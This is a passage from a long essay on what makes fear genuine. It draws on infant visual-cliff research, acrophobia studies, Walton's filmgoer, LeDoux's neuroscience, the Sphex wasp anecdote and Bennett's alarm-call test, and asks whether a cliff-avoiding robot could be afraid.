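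In experiments published as *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013), Audun Dahl, Joseph Campos and their colleagues then randomly assigned infants who could not yet crawl either to 15 days of practice driving a small motorised cart or to no such practice. A dozen seven-month-olds drove the carts, according to *No fear of falling*, an article by the US National Science Foundation. An experimenter then lowered each infant towards the glass. The drivers' hearts sped up more over the deep side than over the shallow side, and this difference was larger than in the infants who had not driven.

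Campos's team thinks the carts taught the infants to use the edges of their vision for balance. When an infant moves herself forwards, her surroundings stream past on both sides. She learns that this streaming goes with her own movement and starts to rely on it to stay upright. At a drop there is nothing nearby to stream past, so she loses that signal. An infant who has only been moved by other people has not learned to rely on the signal, so losing it does not affect her.

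The researchers checked this with a small room whose side walls slide while the infant sits still. Among 27 crawling nine-month-olds, those who swayed more with the walls were more likely to avoid the deep side of the visual cliff. The infants who had driven the cart swayed more than the others, and practice in the cart was associated with a faster heartbeat over the drop only to the extent that it had made them more responsive to the walls. In preliminary results from a later experiment, experienced crawlers were more willing to cross the deep side when the walls were boldly patterned than when they were plain white. The patterns restored some of the missing movement.

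If this is right, even the dizziness that Brandt described depends partly on learning, because the senses can conflict in this way only in people who have learned to rely on their eyes for balance. Campos concludes that infants are wary of losing their balance rather than of heights themselves. But the cart experiment was small, and a faster heartbeat is only indirect evidence of what an infant feels or would do at an edge.

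### A real drop without the glass

The psychologist Karen Adolph doubts that infants avoid a drop out of fear at all. She and Kari Kretch replaced the visual cliff with two platforms, one of which could be lowered in 1 cm steps to make a drop of up to 90 cm. There was no glass, and an experimenter caught any infant who fell. In *Cliff or Step?* (2012), they tested 16 experienced crawlers and 17 new walkers, all 12 months old, and 18 experienced walkers aged 18 months. The experienced crawlers refused to crawl over drops that were too big for them. The new walkers repeatedly stepped over the edge, and did so on half of the trials at 90 cm. The 18-month-olds refused to walk over risky drops but found other ways down.

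Karasik and colleagues tested whether mothers could talk infants out of going over a drop. The infants were 11 crawlers and 10 new walkers aged 12 months, and 9 experienced walkers aged 18 months. The researchers first found the largest drop each infant could usually manage, which averaged 12 cm for the crawlers, 5.4 cm for the new walkers and 16.1 cm for the experienced walkers. At a 90 cm drop, the new walkers tried to walk off on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers told them not to. The new walkers had crawled for about three and a half months before the test, not significantly less than the crawlers' four and a quarter. What they had learned about edges while crawling apparently did not help them when they walked.

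Adolph (2000) argues from such results that infants are not learning to fear heights, since an infant who feared heights should avoid a drop in any posture. In an interview for The World's *Fear of heights seems pretty normal and even sensible* (2015), she says that infants learn what their bodies can do separately for sitting, crawling, moving along while holding on to furniture, and walking. She thinks they can learn this without feeling any fear. The older infants' behaviour fits her view, because they often backed down feet first or slid down on their bottoms, which does not suggest that the drop itself frightened them. In a later experiment with bridges, described by the British Psychological Society, Kretch and Adolph found that infants paid attention to how likely they were to fall but not to how far they would fall.

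These experiments separate the postures less clearly than Adolph argues. An earlier visual cliff experiment found no difference between crawlers and new walkers. Some learning may also carry over from crawling to walking, since walkers who have crawled for longer are better at avoiding both real drops and drops into water. Fear could also be specific to a posture if infants fear losing their balance. But it is then hard to see why new walkers step off a 90 cm drop, since they have had months of crawling in which to start relying on their eyes.

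Part of the dispute is about what counts as fear. Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution* reports a proposal by Adolph and Vanessa LoBue that researchers should speak of fear only if a negative emotional reaction comes with another response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and the response grows with the threat. Infants on the visual cliff meet some of these conditions. Their hearts speed up, and from about 11 months their faces show distress when an experimenter lowers them towards the deep side. But the usual apparatus has only one deep side, so it cannot show whether the reaction grows with the drop.

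Whichever side is right about fear, the older infants' avoidance does not look like a reflex. It depends on what the infant can do, and it does not stop her from reaching the bottom by another route. It also changes with how well her shoes grip, whereas a robot's cliff sensor does not adjust to the robot's wheels. Eighteen-month-olds normally ignore their mothers' advice on gentle slopes because they can tell that they will manage, but they started to follow it even there when experimenters put them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes.

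### What people with acrophobia expect

Adolph's results don't settle where adult fear comes from. Visual height intolerance most often begins between ages 10 and 20, and children who have it early often lose it by age 10. Bad experiences seem to account for few cases. In the survey reported in *Visual height intolerance and acrophobia* (2016), only 13% of those affected traced their first symptoms to a situation that could count as traumatic, such as nearly falling off a roof.

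Many clinicians think that beliefs about danger keep fear of heights going. Ross Menzies and J. Christopher Clarke found some support for this view in 1995, when people with acrophobia rated their chances of falling, and of being hurt by a fall, higher than other people did. In *Fear Similarly Alters Perceptual Estimates of and Actions over Gaps* (2016), fear also rose with the judged chance of falling in 28 of 30 participants. Neither result shows whether people are afraid because they expect to fall, or expect to fall because they take their fear as a sign of danger.

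Another possibility is that people who give a high estimate do not really believe it. Elsey (2020), in *Fighting against fear*, tested this by asking people to bet. In the first of three experiments, with 145 psychology students, some of those who feared heights imagined climbing a ladder three storeys high. Their median estimate of the chance that they would fall or jump was 20%, compared with 2% among students with little fear. The students then competed for €50 by predicting what would happen to 50 phobic patients on such a ladder. The median predictions were 10% and 6%, and the evidence for a difference was weak. However, the students who feared heights still predicted that the ladder would break for 4% of patients, compared with 0% among the others.

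This comparison is flawed because the students gave estimates about themselves but made bets about other people. Elsey fixed this in two further experiments, with 49 and 48 women, which used a large spider instead of a ladder. Each woman estimated how likely the spider was to run onto her bare feet, for instance. She then took the outcome she thought most likely and split €100 between bets that it would and would not happen. Women who feared spiders gave much higher estimates than the others, but the two groups' bets differed far less. The fearful women's estimates were related to how frightened they felt, but there was little evidence that their estimates were related to their bets. Among the women with little fear, estimates and bets agreed well.

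Elsey takes this to mean that fearful people have two ways of representing the threat, and compares them to Gendler's alief and belief. A frightened woman who is asked for a number may report how dangerous the spider feels, whereas betting money makes her consider what will actually happen. Menzies and Clarke's result has the same problem, because a questionnaire about the chance of falling may partly measure fear itself. But the betting evidence about real encounters comes from young women who feared spiders, and nobody in the experiments had a confirmed diagnosis. Some fearful women also bet on the outcome they dreaded, and before they saw the spider, fearful women as a group still bet slightly more on that outcome than the others did.

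Clinicians disagree about how much insight patients have. Until 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual required patients to recognise that their fear was excessive before they could be diagnosed with a phobia. The association dropped the requirement because some patients seemed convinced that their fears were reasonable, though Elsey cites an estimate that such patients are a small minority.

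### Does changing the belief change the fear?

Treatment offers a more direct test. If a patient fears the balcony because she thinks she will fall off it, persuading her that she won't should remove the fear. But facts alone seldom reassure phobic patients, many of whom already accept them. People who fear flying, for example, may know how rarely planes crash.

Treatments that take patients to the feared place work better. Goethe described in his autobiography how he cured himself by climbing the tower of Strasbourg's cathedral day after day. Huppert and colleagues report broad evidence that repeated exposure to real or virtual heights can quickly reduce anxiety and its bodily signs. But most such improvements do not last, and the altered way people control their balance at a height may largely persist even as their anxiety falls. Anxiety and balance also respond differently to increasing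 height. In Wuehr's virtual drops, swaying and stiffness stopped increasing at about 20 metres, whereas anxiety kept rising to about 40 metres in most people and 70 metres in those with acrophobia. If one belief about falling produced both reactions, we would expect them to change together.

Therapists have also used virtual reality to try to change patients' beliefs. In 2018 Daniel Freeman and colleagues published a trial in which a computer-generated coach told patients that we are afraid of heights because "we think something bad is going to happen". Patients then tested such expectations by doing tasks at virtual heights. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to this treatment or to no new treatment, and fear fell far more in the group that received the virtual reality treatment.

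The belief theory predicts a success this large, but so do other theories. Patients who tested their expectations also spent time at virtual heights, and simply getting used to them might have reduced their fear. The trial's main questionnaire also measured how people would interpret situations at a height, including whether they would think they were about to fall. Freeman's result therefore shows that the treatment helps, but not that it helps by changing beliefs. Elsey suggests that experience may work partly by leaving a vivid memory, which a frightened person can recall more easily than a statistic when she is next on a balcony.

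### How much of the fear is hard-wired

The unsteadiness caused by distant surroundings is the most reflex-like part of height fear. It affects everyone, whether or not they expect to fall. But it is not simply hard-wired if Campos is right that infants have to move about by themselves before they rely on their eyes for balance. Humans also appear to learn to avoid drops, although other species may inherit this avoidance. The anxiety has several sources, because a virtual drop can trigger it in someone who is in no danger, and knowing about a real drop makes people cautious even when they cannot see it.

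The visitor is therefore a poor model for a robot whose designer built in every response. She is more like a robot that learned to back away from edges and kept doing so after it was shown proof that the floor was safe. The analogy can still hold with such a robot, since a learned reaction can conflict with belief just as a built-in one can.

The claim that her fear is free of belief is harder to defend. She may not believe that she will fall, but she does believe that she is 4,000 feet up, and the results from Tersteeg's walkers suggest that this kind of knowledge affects how people move. The analogy can use her only as an example of someone who is afraid without believing that the glass will give way. Patients with acrophobia are an even weaker example, because some of them may expect to fall.

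## A frightened filmgoer: what makes a fear genuine

Patients with acrophobia may run from a balcony they call safe, and hardly anyone doubts that they are afraid. Filmgoers also scream at things they know cannot hurt them, but philosophers have argued for almost fifty years about whether this is really fear. We need to know what fear requires before we can say whether a robot that backs away from an edge is afraid.

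The best-known example is in the philosopher Kendall Walton's 1978 article "Fearing Fictions". A man called Charles watches a horror film in which a green slime comes straight at the camera. He shrieks, clutches his chair and says he was afraid of the slime. Walton thinks Charles is wrong. According to Futility Closet's *Fiction and Feeling* (2014), Charles never considered leaving the cinema or calling the police, so Walton denies that he even half-believed he was in danger. Walton calls Charles's state quasi-fear.

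### Why Walton denies that Charles is afraid

Walton's original argument seemed to be that a person must believe something is dangerous to fear it, and Charles does not believe that the slime exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* reports two replies from the philosopher Colin Radford to the suggestion that Charles forgets for a moment that he is watching a film. People who really forgot would probably not enjoy the film, and they would try to do something about what they saw.

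Walton later accepted that fear does not require a belief in danger. *How Emotions About Fictional Objects Motivate Behavior* (Scarantino, 2026) describes his examples from *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). A rabid dog attacked Frances when she was a child, and she now fears all dogs, including gentle old Fido. But she lets her children play with Fido, so she evidently does not believe he is dangerous. Aaron is afraid of flying, although he believes it is safe.

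What separates Charles from Frances and Aaron, in Walton's view, is what they are inclined to do. Frances deliberately gets away when Fido approaches. Once aboard a plane, Aaron has to fight the temptation to get off. Charles feels no such temptation. Walton's argument is then:

1. To fear something, a person must be motivated to avoid it.
2. Charles is not motivated to avoid the slime.
3. So Charles does not fear the slime.

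Walton accepts that Charles's heart pounds, his palms sweat and he feels much as a frightened person does. He regards the bodily reactions as more or less automatic, and explains what Charles says about them by comparing films to games of make-believe. When a father pretends to be a monster and chases his son, the boy imagines that a monster is after him and that he is afraid of it. Charles similarly uses the film to imagine that a slime is coming and that he fears it. He may also really fear something else, such as a heart attack from the excitement.

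Few philosophers have accepted this. Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Quasi-Emotions Revisited*, says the idea of quasi-emotions is one of the most enduring reasons people resist Walton's book. Unlike the boy in the game, who can stop imagining his fear whenever he likes, Charles cannot calm down at will.

### Can a mere thought of danger frighten someone?

Many of Walton's critics think that the thought of danger is enough for fear, whether or not the person believes the danger is real. Peter Lamarque holds that Charles feels genuine fear and that he fears the imagined slime. But according to *Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination*, Lamarque denies that Charles literally fears the slime. This is puzzling, because for a filmgoer, fearing the slime seems to be just fearing an imagined slime.

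Imagined danger affects people. In *Imagery and fear influence height perception* (2009), participants overestimated a balcony's height more after picturing themselves falling, especially if they already feared heights. Gendler counts Charles's reaction as an alief, much like the visitor's on the Skywalk. But neither point refutes Walton's second argument, because he could agree that Charles vividly imagines danger and still deny that Charles is motivated to avoid it.

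Other critics therefore reject the first premise. Christine Tappolet points out that people feel compassion for the victims of Hiroshima without being motivated to help them, since the victims are beyond help. She concludes that emotions need not motivate. However, the example does not show that people can feel fear without any urge to avoid something, and fear seems more closely tied to action than compassion for the dead is.

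Scarantino rejects the second premise instead. He argues that Charles is motivated to avoid the slime but holds himself back because he is enjoying the film. Similarly, Aaron does not demand to be taken home after take-off, because he wants his holiday, but nobody concludes that he has no urge to escape. Charles's tense muscles and racing heart prepare him for action, and filmgoers sometimes do act, by covering their eyes or walking out.

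The bodily evidence is weaker than Scarantino suggests. By his own definition, someone who is motivated to do something has it as a goal, prepares for it and tries to achieve it if circumstances allow. Tense muscles are at most a sign of preparation, and a sudden bang would tense them too, before the person had any goal. Filmgoers' deliberate behaviour also fits the goal of ending an unpleasant experience, which is how Walton explains it. Covering one's eyes achieves that goal, but it would be a hopeless defence against a real slime. Scarantino replies that wanting to end the unpleasant experience is part of how fear motivates people.

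### The same test at the edge of a balcony

A woman with acrophobia who hurries in from a balcony seems to pass Walton's test easily. She is motivated to get away from the drop, so her fear is genuine even if she believes the balcony is safe. Avoiding balconies altogether is less useful evidence because, as Scarantino points out, people who dislike horror films avoid them too, and this shows only what they expect to feel. To compare her with Charles, we have to look at what each does while frightened.

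Walton's explanation of the filmgoer who walks out is then a problem for his own test. If the woman really believes that the balcony is safe, she does not think going indoors will save her from a fall, and the main thing she expects to gain by leaving is relief from her fear. If wanting that relief counts as being motivated by fear, the filmgoer who covers his eyes is also motivated by fear. If it does not, many people with phobias fail the test.

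Walton could answer that her urge is to get away from the drop itself, and that shutting her eyes would not satisfy it. The clinical evidence gives him some support, since closing the eyes only mildly changes the body's reactions in people prone to height fear. A filmgoer presumably calms down faster once he looks away. But that would be only a difference of degree, and Walton needs a sharper distinction to say that she is afraid and Charles is not.

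### When fear conflicts with judgement

Frances's fear of Fido is recalcitrant, meaning that it persists even though she judges that he is not dangerous. Such fear poses a difficulty for the theory, defended by Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, that an emotion is a kind of judgement. If fearing Fido means judging that he is dangerous, then Frances judges both that he is dangerous and that he is not.

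A defender of the theory can accept this and say one of the two judgements is unconscious. Albahari likewise attributes contradictory beliefs to the phobic visitor, but not to the hesitant visitor who walks out onto the glass. But if both are afraid, the judgement theory implies that both hold contradictory judgements. Critics such as Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson think the theory therefore portrays people with ordinary fears as far more confused than they are.

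Perceptual theories treat such a fear more like an optical illusion. A straight pencil in a glass of water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and nobody thinks she is contradicting herself. In the same way, a drop can appear dangerous to someone who judges that she is safe. Laasik, who defends a perceptual theory, describes the clash between a fear of falling and the judgement that there is no danger as "conflict without contradiction".

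This comparison may make recalcitrant fear seem more reasonable than it is. Seeing the pencil as bent is not irrational, but someone who fears a dog she knows to be harmless seems to be making some kind of mistake. Her fear also holds her attention and tempts her to wonder whether the dog is safe after all, whereas someone who understands the illusion is not tempted to believe that the pencil is bent.

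William James avoided the problem by identifying fear with the feeling of bodily changes, such as a racing heart. Such a feeling cannot contradict a judgement, so the visitor's fear needs no special explanation. On this theory Charles is afraid too. But a feeling of one's own heartbeat is not about anything outside the body, so it is hard to say what makes Frances's fear a fear of Fido and not of his lead. Also, if fear is a feeling, a robot that feels nothing cannot be afraid, however well it represents danger. The perceptual theory may not have this consequence.

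### LeDoux's two systems

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux also thinks that fear is a conscious experience, but he denies that it consists of bodily feelings or that it causes the typical reactions to danger. He spent much of his career studying rats that had learned to freeze at a tone paired with an electric shock. He and others traced how signals from the ear reach the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and how it then makes the rat freeze and raises its blood pressure. Researchers called this circuit the fear system. LeDoux (2014) says that the name was a mistake that he had made himself.

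LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, proposes that the brain sends information about a threat by separate routes to the amygdala, which controls defensive behaviour and the body's response, and to circuits in the cortex, which assemble the conscious experience of fear. He would call the amygdala's part a "defensive survival circuit" and keep the word "fear" for the experience. He and Daniel Pine had presented this as a two-system framework in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016).

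Some of his evidence comes from threats that people do not consciously see. If researchers show a threatening picture too briefly for anyone to notice, the amygdala and the body may still respond, but people report no fear, even when pressed. Threats can have similar effects on patients with blindsight, who respond to things they say they cannot see. Stimulating the amygdala directly also produces reactions without fear. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* describes an experiment by Inman and colleagues in which stimulation changed eight people's heart rate, breathing and sweating, but only one of them reported feeling afraid.

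The evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. The patient known as S.M. has lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She reported no more than minimal fear when she handled snakes and spiders or visited a haunted house. But *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* reports that three patients with this kind of damage all had panic attacks when Justin Feinstein and his colleagues had them inhale carbon dioxide. LeDoux takes such results to show that people can feel fear without an amygdala.

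### The case for a single system

In *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, Fanselow and Pennington (2018) argue that one central system, of which the amygdala is a major part, produces the feeling, the behaviour and the bodily response together. As they would expect, S.M. had none of the three when she faced snakes and spiders. They add that the patients who panicked do not support LeDoux's view, because their bodies reacted too. If the amygdala controlled only the body and behaviour, damage to it should have left the feeling without the rest. They suggest that other parts of the system, such as the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain, respond to the most immediate threats.

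They explain the reactions to unseen threats by supposing that a feeling requires a stronger signal than sweating does. A faint threat would then cause sweating without felt fear, even if one system produced both. The same explanation could apply to the people whose amygdala Inman's group stimulated.

A felt fear with no bodily or behavioural response would be harder for them to explain, and they knew of no such case. A 2025 experiment, *Bodily illusion enhances subjective fear of safety-margin violations surrounding the bodily self*, comes a little closer to one. Participants' ratings of their fear of spiders changed with the experimental conditions, but their sweating did not. Different brain systems may produce the two, or the sweating response may only have worn off as the spiders kept appearing. A 2026 paper, *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern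 threats*, cites stronger evidence from Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, who found that felt fear and bodily responses generally rise together but depend on largely separate brain systems. The paper concludes that researchers have not settled how the two are related.

Whether fear involves one system or two affects how researchers can study it. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, still holds that what people say is the best measure of what they feel. On this view, a rat's freezing cannot show that it feels afraid, because the circuit that controls freezing works without consciousness. The faster heartbeats of infants on the visual cliff would be equally weak evidence. Fanselow and Pennington object that this would make animal research useless for understanding fear, and that people's reports are unreliable anyway, since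 a soldier may play down his fear and a patient who wants a prescription may exaggerate hers.

Lundh (2026), reviewing LeDoux's latest book in *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, complains that feelings such as hunger and thirst have no role in LeDoux's account of how nervous systems control the body. Lundh traces this to LeDoux's doubts about what could count as evidence that an animal has feelings. In his 2025 paper, LeDoux does not deny that animals have feelings. He allows that all mammals might have some tacit form of experience, but thinks this is difficult to verify scientifically in creatures that do not speak.

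### Fear as a state with a job to do

Many researchers who study animals define fear by its causes and effects, which lets them avoid the question of feeling. In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, a discussion among six experts, Ralph Adolphs describes fear as a state that explains how a threat changes an animal's thinking and behaviour. He takes no side on the separate question of whether the animal also feels anything.

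On this definition, fear is still more than a reflex. Adolphs (2026) points out in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* that the knee jerk has only one kind of trigger and only moves the leg. A tiger, a man with a gun or the expectation of either can cause fear, and a frightened person may hide, run or fight. Fear also lasts for a while and can grow from anxiety into panic. A mouse shows some of this flexibility when a shadow like a hawk's approaches. One region of its brain adds up the signs of an attack, and another makes it freeze or run, depending partly on how close shelter is.

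Adolphs adds that reflexes are all-or-none, which is an overstatement, since attention changes the strength of the knee jerk. He also says that the line between reflexes and emotions may be partly a matter of convention. Some animal behaviour falls between the two, such as bird courtship, which goes on for some time but follows a fixed pattern that only specific stimuli trigger.

A response can look like terror and still be a reflex. Woodruff (2025), in *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, describes a study in which foxes caught 50 ducks, which went limp in the foxes' jaws. Of these, 29 survived because the foxes put them down or hid them and left. The simplest explanation is that a tight grip triggers the limpness directly, whether or not the duck feels fear. Woodruff recommends that researchers treat fear as an "intervening variable", which they infer to link the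 attack to the behaviour without assuming that the duck feels anything.

LeDoux and Adolphs disagree less than their definitions suggest. Both distinguish the state that organises an animal's defence from the conscious feeling, but Adolphs uses "fear" for the state and LeDoux uses it for the feeling. LeDoux and Fanselow have a more substantive disagreement, about whether the same brain system produces both the state and the feeling.

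### Who meets which condition

These theories supply five candidate conditions for genuine fear. The machine in the table is a robot vacuum cleaner whose only response to a missing floor is to reverse.

| Condition | Charles in the cinema | Person with acrophobia on a balcony | Machine with a retreat reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in danger | No | Sometimes | No |
| Representation of danger | Yes, in imagination | Yes | Doubtful |
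| Motivation to avoid it | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Bodily change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feeling | Yes | Yes | No evidence of any |

The robot comes closest to genuine fear on representation. Adolphs's provisional list of the features of emotions includes representing both a situation and what to do about it. The cliff sensor's signal arguably does both, since it registers that the floor is missing and makes the robot reverse. But the signal probably doesn't represent danger. The robot would register nothing if someone raised a hammer over it, whereas a frightened animal can treat a fall, a predator and a fire as threats.

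The robot moves away from the edge, but the table lists it as having no motivation to avoid danger because it has no other way of pursuing that outcome. If its wheels jammed, it would not look for another way to stay off the stairs. It also shows no bodily change beyond the retreat itself. A designer could add one by making a fan speed up whenever the floor disappeared, but hardly anyone would call the robot afraid. Bodily change is therefore weak evidence of fear unless it serves some purpose, as a racing heart does in an animal that may have to run.

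Frances shows that fear does not require a belief in danger. It does not require fleeing either, since Adolphs notes that a completely paralysed person can be afraid. The main disagreement is about whether fear requires feeling. Adolphs says that an engineer would build the features on his list into an artificial system if it needed states that do the job of emotions. A robot might then have fear in his sense if many kinds of threat could put it in a lasting state that led it to hide, flee or call for help, depending on the situation. On LeDoux's definition, it would also have to be conscious.

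The test for fear therefore differs from the test for belief. If the visitor still trembles despite good evidence that the glass is safe, that is a reason to deny that her trembling comes from a belief that she will fall, but not to deny that she is afraid. Belief also doesn't require feeling, since most people believe that they have heads without feeling anything about it, whereas on LeDoux's view fear does. Giving a robot new information about the floor can help to show whether its retreat depends on a belief. To find out whether it is afraid in Adolphs's sense, an observer would have to threaten it in several ways and see whether one lasting state produces different defences, though a robot that passed might still feel nothing.

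## A digger wasp and an alarm call: testing a response by changing the circumstances

Threatening a robot in several ways is one example of a general method: changing the circumstances to see whether a response changes with them. The best-known experiment of this kind tested a wasp. Philosophers and cognitive scientists cited it for decades as proof that insects act mechanically, although the naturalist who devised it had also reported wasps that changed their behaviour.

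### Forty inspections

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it there as food for her young. When she brings the cricket home, she leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone as if to check that all is well, comes out and drags the cricket in. In *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), the American engineer Dean Wooldridge described what happens if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance but goes in to check again. If the experimenter moves the cricket again, she repeats the check, and one wasp did this forty times.

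Wooldridge compared the wasp's routine to a computer's stored subroutines, which run whenever certain input data appear. In *Sphex*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter coined the word "sphexishness" for this quality and proposed that being conscious is just having as much of the opposite quality as possible. In another passage, quoted by the philosopher Feser (2013), he suggested that people have a kind of "loop detector" that alerts them when they keep doing the same thing. Daniel Dennett returned to the wasp several times over thirty years. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to express a common fear about free will, that human beings may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

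The story illustrates a simple test for a reflex, which is whether the response continues after it has stopped serving its purpose. The wasp looked into her burrow a moment ago, so looking again seems pointless. If she went in to find out whether the burrow was safe, she should remember the answer and take the cricket straight in. If a cricket lying at the entrance triggers the visit, she will go in every time.

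### What Fabre and the Peckhams saw

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin. Wooldridge did not say where he found it, but his references include *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which tells it in much the same way and credits the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. The same paragraph in that book ends with a contrary result from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. Wooldridge mentioned neither Fabre nor the Peckhams, so his readers had little chance of checking the story.

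Fabre's own results, published in 1879, were mixed. The wasp that went in alone forty times belonged to a colony in which every wasp he tested was equally persistent. In another colony of the same species, some distance away, a wasp went in alone two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same sooner or later. At a third site, the wasps went in alone again every time he moved the cricket. Fabre concluded that the persistent wasps were the majority, but he did not say why. In a later book, *More Hunting Wasps*, he reported that a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, also kept going in alone however often he moved her prey.

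Fabre believed that God had created each species with its instincts, and his conclusion suited that belief. The Peckhams were Darwinians and expected insects to vary. They tested one American grasshopper-hunting wasp on three days. She took the grasshopper straight in after they had moved it five times on the first day, four times on the next and about seven times on the last.

Later researchers found that wasps varied in how many times they repeated the visit. In 1941 the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends reported that a caterpillar-hunting sand wasp repeated it up to twenty times before dragging the caterpillar in. In 1959 Walter Teschner saw no more than three or four repeats in another species of sand wasp. Jane Brockmann's 1985 study was the most systematic. She moved the prey of 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species to as many as 15 positions around each burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps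 repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke off and took the prey straight in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

### What is wrong with the wasp test

The test would have faults even if every wasp had kept repeating the visit forever. To say that a response has stopped serving its purpose, an experimenter has to know what the purpose is. Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round, so they can come out head first and grab the prey. These wasps have to go in again unless they learn another way of turning. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow. Parasites may be another reason to look again.

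Breaking out of the loop does not show that the wasp has understood anything either, because a reflex may weaken when the same stimulus is repeated. If the Peckhams' wasp had understood on the first day that further checks were pointless, we would expect her to make fewer on later days, but on the last day she made more. A robot could also pass the test if its designer added a rule to skip the check after four repeats.

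The test also covers only a small part of a wasp's behaviour. Baerends gave his sand wasps plaster nests whose contents he could alter. Each wasp looked after several nests at once, and after a single inspection she adjusted how many caterpillars she brought to a nest, even on the following day. Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered paralysed caterpillars to heath sand wasps at different stages of nesting. Whether a wasp accepted one depended strongly on what she had found when she inspected her young. She makes these inspections without prey, so they differ from the visits in the *Sphex* story, but they show that her response to the same caterpillar can depend on information she gathered earlier. Watching her go in and out forty times would not have revealed this.

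Hofstadter joked that the experimenter might be the one in the rut, and Keijzer makes a similar remark about the people who kept repeating the story. He suggests two reasons why the story has survived. The first is that it pleases both people who think minds are quite unlike machines, because an apparently clever insect turns out to be a mere mechanism, and people who think minds are machines, because what is true of the wasp may be true of us. The second, for which he has only indirect evidence, is that people automatically sort what they see into agents and things, and a wasp stops looking like an agent once an experimenter can restart her at will.

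Some philosophers kept the example after learning of the doubts. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels wrote in a 2007 footnote that the general idea was clear enough even if the wasp could not illustrate it. According to Feser, Dennett eventually acknowledged that the standard account was oversimplified. *Talk by Fred Keijzer, PhD*, a summary of a later lecture, reports that people now retell the story as an example of how researchers underestimated insects. But NC State University's *Case Study* still presents Fabre's experiment to students as a clear illustration of innate behaviour, which it calls highly rigid.

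### Bennett's alarm call

A better test would specify which circumstances to change and what each explanation predicts. Bennett devises one for an animal whose call, like the scream at the eagle, may be either a reflex response to a dark patch in the sky or a warning that a predator is near.

The observer first presents the dark patch in many different settings. If the animal calls each time, the trigger explanation gains support. Next she looks for other things that produce the call. If she finds dozens of unlike sights, sounds and smells, she needs a separate trigger for each, and Bennett thinks she is then under growing pressure to find one explanation that replaces the list. She may find none, or she may discover a stimulus she had missed, such as a faint smell or a high-pitched sound, that was present every time. Or she may find that the occasions have nothing in common except that each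 gave the animal evidence of a predator. If they share nothing simpler, Bennett says, she is entitled to conclude that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby.

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, turns this into a general rule. An observer should explain behaviour by a belief about predators only if she needs the idea of a predator to say what the occasions have in common. The common feature must be *evidence* of a predator rather than an actual predator, because the animal can be wrong. A monkey that calls at a stuffed leopard is mistaken, but the occasion still belongs with the others because it resembles those when a leopard is present. The observer must also compare the occasions as the animal perceives them, since twelve scenes that look quite different to a human may all smell the same to a monkey.

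When a single sensory description and a description in terms of evidence both fit, Bennett prefers the sensory one. Suppose one simple mechanism ties the flick of a chameleon's tongue to the position of a fly. We could still say the chameleon does what it thinks will get it food, but Bennett thinks the mechanism gives us reason to withdraw that description. The same goes for the robot vacuum cleaner, since all its retreats follow a single kind of sensor reading.

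Christopher Peacocke objected that this rule would deny any thought or purpose to a creature because it had only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that having one way of moving doesn't rule them out, provided that many different clues set it off. So the animal's alarm call can sound the same every time. Strictly speaking, the animal must also want its companions to be safe and think that calling will help. An observer could see whether it still calls when alone, though experiments with rewards test desires more thoroughly.

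### Twelve clues and a bell

Suppose an observer studies monkeys that live among leopards. She finds twelve things that make them call: a spotted coat in the grass, a growl, a cough, a fresh paw print, the smell of urine, claw marks on a tree, a carcass on a branch, eyes shining at night, a bolting herd, a bird's alarm call, frogs suddenly falling silent, and the mewing of a cub. She presents each one ten times, and the monkeys call on 114 of the 120 trials. In another 120 trials, she uses equally striking sights, sounds and smells that have nothing to do with leopards, and the monkeys call on only 6.

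These results could be explained by twelve separate triggers or by a belief. They could even be explained by a single trigger, the scent of leopard, if she kept the equipment for the leopard trials beside a leopard skin and all of it picked up the smell. To test this, she cleans the equipment and repeats the trials.

She then needs a thirteenth clue that is not already on any list of triggers. All the monkeys have seen and heard a small bell ring, and they ignore the sound. She muffles the bell and hangs it round the neck of a leopard, which 20 monkeys see through a window. Another 20 see the muffled bell round the neck of a goat. The next day she rings the bell behind a bush. No monkey has ever heard the bell ring near a leopard, so a monkey that calls has apparently combined what it knew about the bell with what it saw through the window.

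Finally, she removes an old clue's link with leopards. She lets 20 monkeys find and examine the loudspeaker that produces the growl, then plays the growl from it again.

The table shows how many monkeys in each group of 20 should call if about 95% call when something prompts them to and about 5% call otherwise. She uses clean equipment throughout.

| What the observer does | Twelve separate triggers | One hidden scent | Belief that a leopard is near |
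|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an old clue without the scent | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| Rings the bell for monkeys that saw it on the leopard | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Rings the bell for monkeys that saw it on the goat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plays the growl after the monkeys examine the loudspeaker | 19 | 1 | 1 |

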